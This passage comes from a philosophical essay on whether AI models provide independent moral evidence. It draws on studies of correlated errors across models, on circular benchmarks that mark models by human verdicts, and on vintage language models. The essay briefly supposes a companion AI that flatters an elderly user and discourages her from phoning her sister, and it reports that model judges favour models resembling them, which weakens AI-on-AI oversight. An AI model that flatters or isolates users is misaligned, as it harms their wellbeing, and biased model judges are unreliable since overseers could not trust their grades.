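For 1,000 people whose errors have a correlation of 0.1, this is 1,000 divided by 100.9, or about 10.

| People | Correlation 0 | Correlation 0.1 | Correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 5.3 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 9.9 | 2.0 |

However many people we add, the effective number never exceeds 1/*r*. At a correlation of 0.1, a million people count as only about 10 independent ones, and the 999,000 opinions after the first thousand add almost nothing. Finding a few people whose errors had different causes would help much more.

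This formula applies to averages of numerical estimates. Yes-or-no verdicts need a more complicated calculation, but shared errors limit their value in the same way. A large effective number does not help if each verdict has a likelihood ratio of 1.

### Do different models make the same mistakes?

Someone who distrusts one model may ask several, made by different companies. This helps only if they tend to go wrong in different places.

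Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using answers from more than 350 models on two public leaderboards. They measured how often two models picked the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. This is a better test than overall agreement, because two good models will often agree just by being right.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
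|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company shared more mistakes. More accurate models also shared more mistakes, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

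They also had 20 models rate how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions. They then simulated a group of firms with the same vacancy, each of which interviewed its top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked people at random, an applicant's chance of getting no interviews would be 0.75 to the power of 20, or about 0.3%. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20% of applicants got none. Some of them may have been unsuitable for the job, so the difference isn't necessarily all due to error. But the models' ratings were not independent, so an applicant whom one model rejected was more likely to be rejected by the others.

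Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable. They studied 130 models, using a different measure that also accounts for a model's confidence in each answer. The models in both studies are much weaker than today's, so the figures may have changed, but neither study gives any reason to expect better models to make more varied mistakes.

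Neither study provides much evidence about ethics. Kim and colleagues used exam questions and résumés, and their main results include no separate figures for moral questions. Goel and colleagues measured the trend on difficult exam questions and reasoning puzzles. A separate experiment in their paper used 15 sets of questions, including one set on utilitarian judgements.

These studies would be difficult to repeat in ethics without an agreed answer key. A researcher could measure how often models agree about locked doors, but not how much of that agreement is shared error.

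*Agreement Is Not Alignment (2026)* measured agreement among models and people about moral cases. Both gave a verdict on each case and selected the moral principles behind it. The most advanced models agreed with one another about these principles more than the people agreed with one another, and much more than the models agreed with the people. The study scored the overlap between two selections by dividing the number of principles in both by the number in at least one. If one person chooses honesty and loyalty and another chooses honesty and fairness, they share one principle out of three, for a score of 0.33. The average score between models and people was lowest, at 0.235, for principles about duties.

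The models and the people often selected different principles for the same verdict. A model could still have learned the verdict from people and produced the principle afterwards, so the difference doesn't show that it reached the verdict independently. The models also learned from overlapping text, so a user who asks five of them has good reason to count their answers as far fewer than five independent judgements.

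### Marking models by human answers

If tests showed that models were good at ethics, a user could give the models' verdicts more weight. Most existing tests can't show this, because they use human verdicts as the answer key. Snoswell and colleagues found that 52 of the 69 papers they surveyed (75%) compared models' judgements with a reference standard. These standards ranged from the opinions of paid online workers to those of experts. Some papers took their cases from an online forum where people describe a quarrel and strangers vote on who was in the wrong.

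A high score on such a test shows that a model can predict what those people think. It is circular to cite the score as evidence that the model judges well and then cite the model's judgements as evidence that people are right.

A high score limits how much the model's agreement can add. Suppose that human opinion is right in three cases out of four and that a model agrees with it in 99% of cases. At best, the model disagrees only where people are wrong, and its agreement would then raise the probability that people are right from 0.75 to just under 0.76. A model that scored 100% would add nothing. In the best case the disagreements would be very valuable, but the test would count them all as mistakes.

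*Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2026) compares this with arithmetic. Many people believe that division always makes a number smaller. A program that perfectly predicted people's answers would make the same mistake, so it would not be good at arithmetic. We can spot the mistake because we can work out that 6 divided by one half is 12. Most disputed moral questions have no similar procedure that everyone accepts.

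People's verdicts may not even add up to a consistent answer key. Three carers, for instance, might disagree about a resident as follows.

| Carer | Is he in danger at night? | Would such danger justify a lock? | May we lock his door? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second | Yes | No | No |
| Third | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each carer is consistent, but the majority accepts both reasons for the lock and rejects the lock. A model that gave the majority's answer to every question would contradict itself and still get full marks. Snoswell and colleagues mention this problem as one reason to give up the search for a moral answer key, except in extreme cases. Their main reason is that reasonable people can disagree about most complicated moral problems.

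They would rather test whether a model is reasonable, meaning that its verdicts fall within an acceptable range, it gives good reasons for them, it treats similar cases alike, and its mistakes are understandable. Of the papers they surveyed, 41% tested consistency and only 15% tested whether verdicts were reasonable. Testing for reasonableness is a sensible way to choose a model that people with different moral views can work with. But people still have to decide what counts as an acceptable verdict or a good reason, and the priests would set those standards differently. Consistency depends less on human opinion, but consistent verdicts can still be false.

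Kilov and colleagues tried to measure moral skill without relying on verdicts. They asked six models and members of the public to pick out what mattered in a situation, weigh it, give reasons, reach a conclusion and say what else they would want to know. Then 590 people compared the answers in pairs. On 12 cases from earlier research, no model did significantly worse than the public on any of the five tasks, and GPT-4o did better on four. In a second experiment, which used new cases full of irrelevant details, several models were significantly worse than the public at picking out what mattered. These were fairly old models, and Lazar has since reported that newer ones are better at this than people. The first experiment still relied on people to judge the answers, so its results show which answers people find more skilful.

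Some developers replace the human assessors with another model, which can make the problem worse. Goel and colleagues asked nine models to judge whether other models' answers to exam questions were correct. Each judge gave higher marks to models that resembled it, even after the researchers allowed for how accurate those models were. For example, one of Alibaba's models judged a smaller model in the same family to be right 71% of the time and one of Meta's models to be right 67% of the time. On a multiple-choice version of the exam, which had an answer key, the smaller Alibaba model scored 41% and Meta's scored 51%. Developers who used one model to grade another's moral answers would have no such key, so they could easily mistake resemblance to the judge for moral skill.

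### What a derived judge can still add

The calculations so far assume that a listener who knows what people think has already worked out everything that follows from it. Real people haven't, so a model that adds no new testimony may still help them use the testimony they have.

A model can expose an inconsistency. The night nurse may think it acceptable to lock in a confused man of 85 and outrageous to lock in a confused man of 30, although both are equally likely to wander. If a model points this out, she has to find a relevant difference between the men or change one of her views. She doesn't need to trust the model's moral judgement, because she can see the conflict for herself. Goldman distinguished between accepting a conclusion because you can follow the argument and accepting it because the speaker seems to be an expert. When the nurse can follow the argument, it doesn't matter that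 the model learned everything it used from people. But the inconsistency doesn't show which view she should give up, and if she accepts the model's recommendation on that, she is again relying on its moral judgement.

A model can also *find implications that nobody had noticed*. One report may record that residents fall most often when they hurry to the toilet in the dark, and another that most of those who wander at night are looking for a toilet. Someone who has read only one of the reports will not see that a light and a clear sign on the toilet door might reduce both problems and make the lock unnecessary. All the information was already in the human record, so an ideal reader of it would learn nothing from the model, but the manager of the home might learn a great deal. She can then test the suggestion by putting up a sign.

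Finally, a model can *average out individual error*. The order in which philosophers read two trolley cases influences their verdicts, but a model that has learned from many people who read the cases in different orders might give an answer closer to the middle. If people's errors have a correlation of 0.1, the average of 1,000 judgements has a typical error about a third as large as one person's, compared with about a thirtieth if the errors were independent.

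A learner can sometimes do better than its teacher. Goel and colleagues trained larger models on answers from smaller ones, using the 15 sets of questions that included utilitarian judgements. The larger models' average accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.5%, above their teachers' 79.2%. They improved most on tasks where they and their teachers had made different mistakes before training, which suggests that they combined what they learned from their teachers with what they had already learned.

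A model trained on human moral judgements might similarly become more reliable than most of the people who made them, if those people had detected something and their mistakes were varied enough to cancel out. Someone who had heard from only one or two of those people would then have good reason to listen to the model. But averaging the priests' opinions about rank would remove the effects of a bad night's sleep or a personal grudge, but not their shared belief in rank.

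## Whether an AI could observe human goods for itself

The priests' model learned to keep labourers away from the well because it was trained on the priests' judgements. But people also write about the well without judging anyone. A steward notes that eleven labourers fell ill in the dry month. A mother writes that her son walked four miles to the river and fainted on the way back.

Boyd thinks people learn about goodness by observing human needs, so for him notes like these are closer to the real evidence than the priests' opinions are. A model trained on human writing could then learn from both *verdicts* about what is right or wrong and *records of welfare*, which describe what helped or harmed people. A model that reasoned from the records might reach a moral conclusion that is missing from all the verdicts.

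A sentence can contain both a moral judgment and a factual report, as in "He got the flogging he deserved and could not stand for a week." An egalitarian who rejects the judgment can still learn something from the report, and so could a model.

### A prison and its records

Imagine a country that keeps some prisoners alone in their cells for months. Its ministers, judges and newspapers all approve, because they believe solitude makes men repent. Nobody has ever written that the practice is wrong. The prisons also keep arrival registers, infirmary logs and lists of deaths. Developers train a model on all these writings and records, and it produces the following argument.

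1. Many isolated prisoners stop sleeping, hear voices and injure themselves.
2. Isolation causes much of this suffering.
3. Isolation does not reduce violence in prison or crime after release.
4. So isolation causes serious suffering without any benefit that makes up for it.
5. It is wrong to make people suffer seriously without such a benefit.
6. So it is wrong to isolate prisoners in this way.

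The first step is a report of observations. A doctor saw the cuts on a man's arm, and the man told the doctor about the voices. The model has only their descriptions, but a historian would be in the same position.

The second step is an inference that is easy to get wrong. Suppose 12 in 100 isolated prisoners injure themselves in a year, compared with 3 in 100 of the others. The difference might arise because governors isolate men who are already disturbed. But if one region puts new arrivals in single cells whenever any are free, and in shared cells otherwise, luck largely decides who is alone. If 8 in 100 of the men in single cells there injure themselves, compared with 3 in 100 of the men who share, isolation probably accounts for the extra 5. Nobody may have noticed this, because the registers were in one office and the infirmary logs in another. The third step needs similar comparisons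 of assaults and later convictions.

The fifth step is the moral premise, and no infirmary log contains it. The model could still learn it from the country's writing. The same newspapers that praise solitary cells might condemn a farmer who kept his dog chained in a dark cellar, because the animal suffered for nothing. The model would combine a principle people already accept with facts they had never put together, and reach a verdict none of them had reached.

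Defenders of the cells could still reject the argument. A judge might reject the fifth step because he thinks guilty men deserve to suffer. A chaplain might reject the fourth because he thinks repentance is a great benefit even for a man who later steals again. Better statistics would not refute either of them. The fourth step looks factual, but whether something is a benefit depends partly on what is worth having.

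Boyd would see a smaller gap between the records and the conclusion. He describes goodness as a cluster of human goods, including friendship and control over one's own life. If he is right, evidence that isolation deprives men of both, and gives nobody anything comparable, is enough to show that isolation is bad. He would still need a theory of obligation to show that the prison must not isolate them.

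### Models that have read only old books

A real model might follow the sermons rather than the infirmary logs, because most of the writers it learned to predict approved of solitary confinement. It might accurately describe what isolation does to prisoners and still approve of the practice.

Ordinary current models are unsuitable for testing this because they have also learned from later condemnations. Researchers can't solve this just by telling a model to answer as if it were 1850. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) warns that models may import present-day knowledge and norms into the past even after careful prompting or fine-tuning. Fine-tuning a model on old text produced imitations that an automated judge mistook for real period writing, but people could still tell the difference. Training a model from scratch only on old text can avoid the problem,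 at least in principle.

Several groups have now trained language models only on old text. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, call these "vintage" language models, a phrase they credit to Owain Evans. Their model, talkie, learned only from English text published before 1931. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* lists books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and case law among talkie's sources. Scientific journals and case law contain many descriptions of injury and illness, so talkie has probably learned from records of people's welfare as well as from the opinions of the time.

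The little evidence about such models' attitudes is discouraging. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes models trained on Polish text from before 1918. Given the period phrase "The Jewish question in Galicia", a small model produced a stock antisemitic figure, the Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness. A larger one imitated a demographic report and made up the numbers. It put the number of foreign Jews at 700,000 and, three lines away, the number in the whole province at 82,000. This is a single sample, and the prompt invited such output. When the larger model received a neutral opening for a news item, it wrote a birth notice. But the invented figures point to a danger in relying on records to correct verdicts, because a model can also fabricate records that suit a prejudice.

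No published study appears to have tested whether a vintage model can reach a moral conclusion that is supported by the records of its time but contradicts the moral judgments people made then. Researchers could test this by training two models on text from the same period, one on the full collection and the other on the same collection without the infirmary logs and prisoners' memoirs. If the first model was more critical of solitary confinement, the difference would be due to those records.

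Existing models do not quite allow this comparison. talkie-lm's *talkie 13b* page offers a modern model with the same design and amount of training computation as talkie. But the modern model was trained on both later verdicts and later records, so a difference between the models would not show which of these had mattered. According to the page, the developers also improved talkie's chat version by using another language model to judge its answers. A modern judge might have rewarded modern attitudes along with clear writing.

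Testers could avoid this by using the version without chat training and comparing the probabilities it assigns to two endings of the same sentence, such as "solitary confinement is a mercy" and "solitary confinement is a cruelty". *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) already compares models with cut-off dates from 1875 to 1930 by measuring how well each predicts text from before and after its own date. Testers would also have to check the model's factual predictions, such as whether isolated men go mad. If the model predicts that they do but still gives "mercy" the higher probability, the records have affected its factual predictions without changing its moral verdict. If it gets the facts wrong as well, it may be too weak at reasoning to test.

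### Evidence beyond text

Developers can also give an AI system data that nobody has turned into prose. Much of it still depends on what people report.

| Source | What it can add | How it depends on human reports |
|---|---|---|
| Health records | Weight, injuries, prescriptions and deaths | Patients describe their symptoms, and staff choose what to write down |
| Randomised trials | Whether a change in treatment causes a change in health | Many trials measure pain or mood by questionnaire |
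| Sensors | Sleep, movement and heart rate | People had to say when they were afraid before anyone could learn what fear does to the heart |
| Conversations with users | How people feel, and their answers to further questions | Almost entirely |

Sensors depend least on human reports. Suppose the care home fits one to the confused old man's door. The night staff write "settled" in his notes, but the sensor records that he tried the handle forty times between two and four in the morning. An AI that receives this data has evidence about him that no one has put into words. It still needs some knowledge of people to work out whether he was frightened, restless or looking for a toilet.

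An AI talking with someone can ask follow-up questions, which it can't do when reading old logs. A system that keeps an elderly woman company might ask her why she has stopped eating. But if developers then train it on her ratings of its answers, those ratings measure what she thinks of the conversation rather than how she is. She might rate highly a companion that flatters her and discourages her from phoning her sister.

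Relying on people's reports of how they feel is different from relying on their moral judgements. A prisoner who says his back hurts after a flogging is describing his own state. The official who ordered the flogging can accept the report, since he meant the punishment to hurt. A prisoner who thinks he deserved the flogging still feels the pain, so his report does not just repeat the morality he grew up with.

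Such reports can be useful even when they are unreliable. Suppose isolated prisoners complain 90% of the time when they are miserable and, because they hope to be moved, 30% of the time when they are not. A complaint then has a likelihood ratio of 3. A chaplain who would praise the cells whether or not they made prisoners miserable may be more honest, but his praise has a likelihood ratio of 1, so the complaint is better evidence about whether the prisoners are miserable.

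Moral opinions can still get into the records. A prison doctor who thinks convicts are liars may write "shamming" where another doctor would write "in pain". A model could sometimes correct for this by looking at what happened next. If many of the supposed shammers died within a month, the death records are evidence against the doctor's notes. But a model cannot recover complaints that the doctor never wrote down.

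### Judging pain without feeling it

Humans usually rely on sympathy to see how others are doing. Boyd thought that other kinds of inquirer might instead apply a powerful theory of human psychology, perhaps without being able to state it. He suspected that some sociopaths and con artists already do this. A swindler may work out that a widow is lonely from the way she keeps him talking at the door, without feeling anything for her.

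A contrary view is that nobody can understand suffering without having felt something. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog considers a version of this worry, that an AI that cannot experience pleasure or pain might be unable to see that pleasure is desirable and pain is not. The blogger replies that AIs will probably pick up many human intuitions from their training data, and that current models already classify pointless intense pain as bad. An AI might get the right opinion this way, but the opinion would come from humans, so treating it as further evidence would count the same human intuitions twice.

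The essay's other reply is that if moral reflection requires consciousness, people should build conscious AIs to do it. Such an AI could use introspection, which Boyd counts as observation, but it would still have to find out whether the things that hurt it also hurt humans.

Railton (2020) argues in *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial* that an artificial system does not need feelings like ours to respond to what matters ethically. Human beings understand one another partly by simulating what others are going through. Railton thinks a machine could do this "without 'reliving the experience'". It would need to become good at modelling people's inner states from their behaviour, and to give weight to their goals when choosing what to do.

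He compares this with translation. A program translating a French poem could choose the well-known line "Where are the snows of yesteryear?" over the flat "Where are the snows of previous years?" without feeling any nostalgia. Similarly, an obstetrician who has never given birth may be better than most mothers at judging which labour is going wrong.

But the obstetrician has felt other pains, and that may be how he knows that pain is worth relieving. Someone who burns her hand seems to learn both that people avoid pain and that pain is bad. If experience does teach this, a machine without feelings could still work out how much the prisoners suffer, but it would have to rely on people's word for the moral premise in the prison argument. At least a very large number of people could vouch for that premise from their own experience.

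### Understanding without caring

Boyd also thought that a non-human inquirer could understand the facts about moral goodness and still be entirely indifferent to them when choosing how to act. In humans, sympathy supplies both the knowledge and the concern, but he regarded this as a contingent fact about human psychology. A machine that understood people through a theory could have the knowledge without the concern.

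Railton suggests, and hopes, that fully developed general intelligence and sensitivity to ethical matters may have a common source, so that nobody could easily remove one without damaging the other. His evidence comes partly from psychopaths. According to the research he cites, they have trouble paying attention, controlling their impulses and foreseeing bad outcomes, including for themselves, contrary to their popular image as coolly rational.

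He admits that manipulative people can be intelligent and do well for a long time, but he answers that exploiting a community that shares knowledge is easier than building and sustaining one, and that the greatest gains in knowledge come from such communities. This may be a good reason for machines to cooperate with one another and with people who have something to offer. It is a weaker reason to care about a prisoner in solitary confinement, who has very little to offer. The evidence about psychopaths also concerns human brains, where sympathy and foresight may depend on some of the same mechanisms.

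An indifferent system could still provide useful evidence, as a thermometer does for a doctor. But its aims would affect what it learned. A swindler notices that a widow is lonely because he can profit from it, but may never notice that she is going deaf. Similarly, a system trained to keep people talking might become excellent at recognizing what holds their attention but remain poor at recognizing whether the conversations do them any good.

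### Learning ethics as children do

Railton does not think developers should program moral principles into machines, since philosophers disagree about the principles and people need a lot of experience to apply any of them. He also does not want machines simply to adopt the values of whoever is nearby. He points out that children do neither. In their second year, they try to help a stranger struggling with a task, without encouragement or reward. Three- and four-year-olds in a range of cultures resist an adult's rule if they think it is harmful or unfair, and give that as their reason.

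On his account, children learn this much as they learn about objects and language. They try to predict what the people around them will do, and they predict better once they recognise that others have aims and feelings. He suggests that machines could learn similarly by watching people for many hours and working with them. A system that helps students or monitors the health of someone living alone already has to find out what people need.

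Railton supports this picture of moral judgement with informal polls of his students. About 75% say you should not push a large man off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley. In a second case, you could beckon to a man standing beyond the track and lure him into the trolley's path. Between 60% and 70% say you should not do it, although you would be some distance away and would never touch him. In a third case, you wave five workers off the track, and another man misunderstands and steps in front of the trolley. Here 70% to 90% say you should wave.

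If these results are right, Singer's point about close-range violence cannot fully explain the footbridge verdict, because beckoning involves no violence of that kind. Railton noticed that students would trust a roommate less after learning that he had pushed or beckoned, but mostly not if he had waved. He suggests that people judge these acts partly by imagining what sort of person would do them. He calls the polls only suggestive, since they were not controlled experiments.

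A machine could probably learn to predict whom people trust, but one that had watched only the priests' society would learn to predict their trust in a man who keeps to his rank. The children who object to a harmful rule are a more promising case, because they seem to respond to the harm rather than to what adults say about it. However, they have been hurt themselves, so they do not show that a learner without feelings would object.

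### Deciding what goodness is

Even if an AI system could predict better than any doctor or economist what would make people healthy, friendly and free, Lenman would still ask how it knew that goodness consists in these things. Bentham thought goodness was pleasure, and Moore gave a special place to the experience of beauty and to close friendship. Lenman thinks we should use observation when choosing between such answers, but that observation alone cannot settle the choice.

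An AI's skill at prediction would not remove the difficulty. Bentham's Bulldog describes a plan by Carl Shulman to train several very capable AIs that reason in different ways, some relying more on intuition and others more on simplicity. People would test them on questions with checkable answers, in subjects such as mathematics and forecasting, and then ask the best performers philosophical questions. Bentham's Bulldog concedes that the best methods for checkable questions may not be the best for philosophical ones, and that reaching the right moral view may require starting with the right intuitions. In the prison example, the plan would give people good reason to trust an AI about what isolation does to prisoners, but much less reason to trust it over the judge who thinks that the guilty deserve to suffer.

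One reply uses Boyd's comparison of goodness with health. Doctors learned what health consists of by studying sick and healthy people, and Boyd thinks people can learn what goodness consists of in the same way. An AI might speed this up. For example, it might find that prisoners deprived of all company soon lose their health and their ability to make decisions, which would be a reason to count company among the central human goods.

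Lenman has criticised an argument from health, though his target was the neuroscientist Sam Harris rather than Boyd. He imagines a Dr Crazy who wants medicine to maximise the number of cancer cells in the world. Nobody would take this doctor seriously, but Lenman thinks we can explain that by saying health is our goal and cancer is not, without supposing that some objective truth supports us. Boyd could answer that Dr Crazy has changed the subject, and that "health" still refers to what it always did. This answer works less well against the judge or the priests, who are taking part in the same argument about how to treat people but think desert or rank matters more than need.

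Lenman reports that Boyd, in a later paper, separated the study of what "good" refers to from a second task, in which we "satisfy ourselves" that it refers to "things we actually admire". Lenman remarks that Boyd says little about the second task, and that it sounds closer to constructivism than to realism.

Suppose an AI showed, from excellent records, that human goods support one another best in a society with firm hereditary ranks. On Boyd's theory, this would be evidence that such ranks are good. Most egalitarians would first look for a mistake in the records. If they found none, some would give up their objection to the ranks, as doctors have given up mistaken ideas about health. Others would conclude that goodness is not the cluster Boyd described, relying on a moral intuition to reject his theory.
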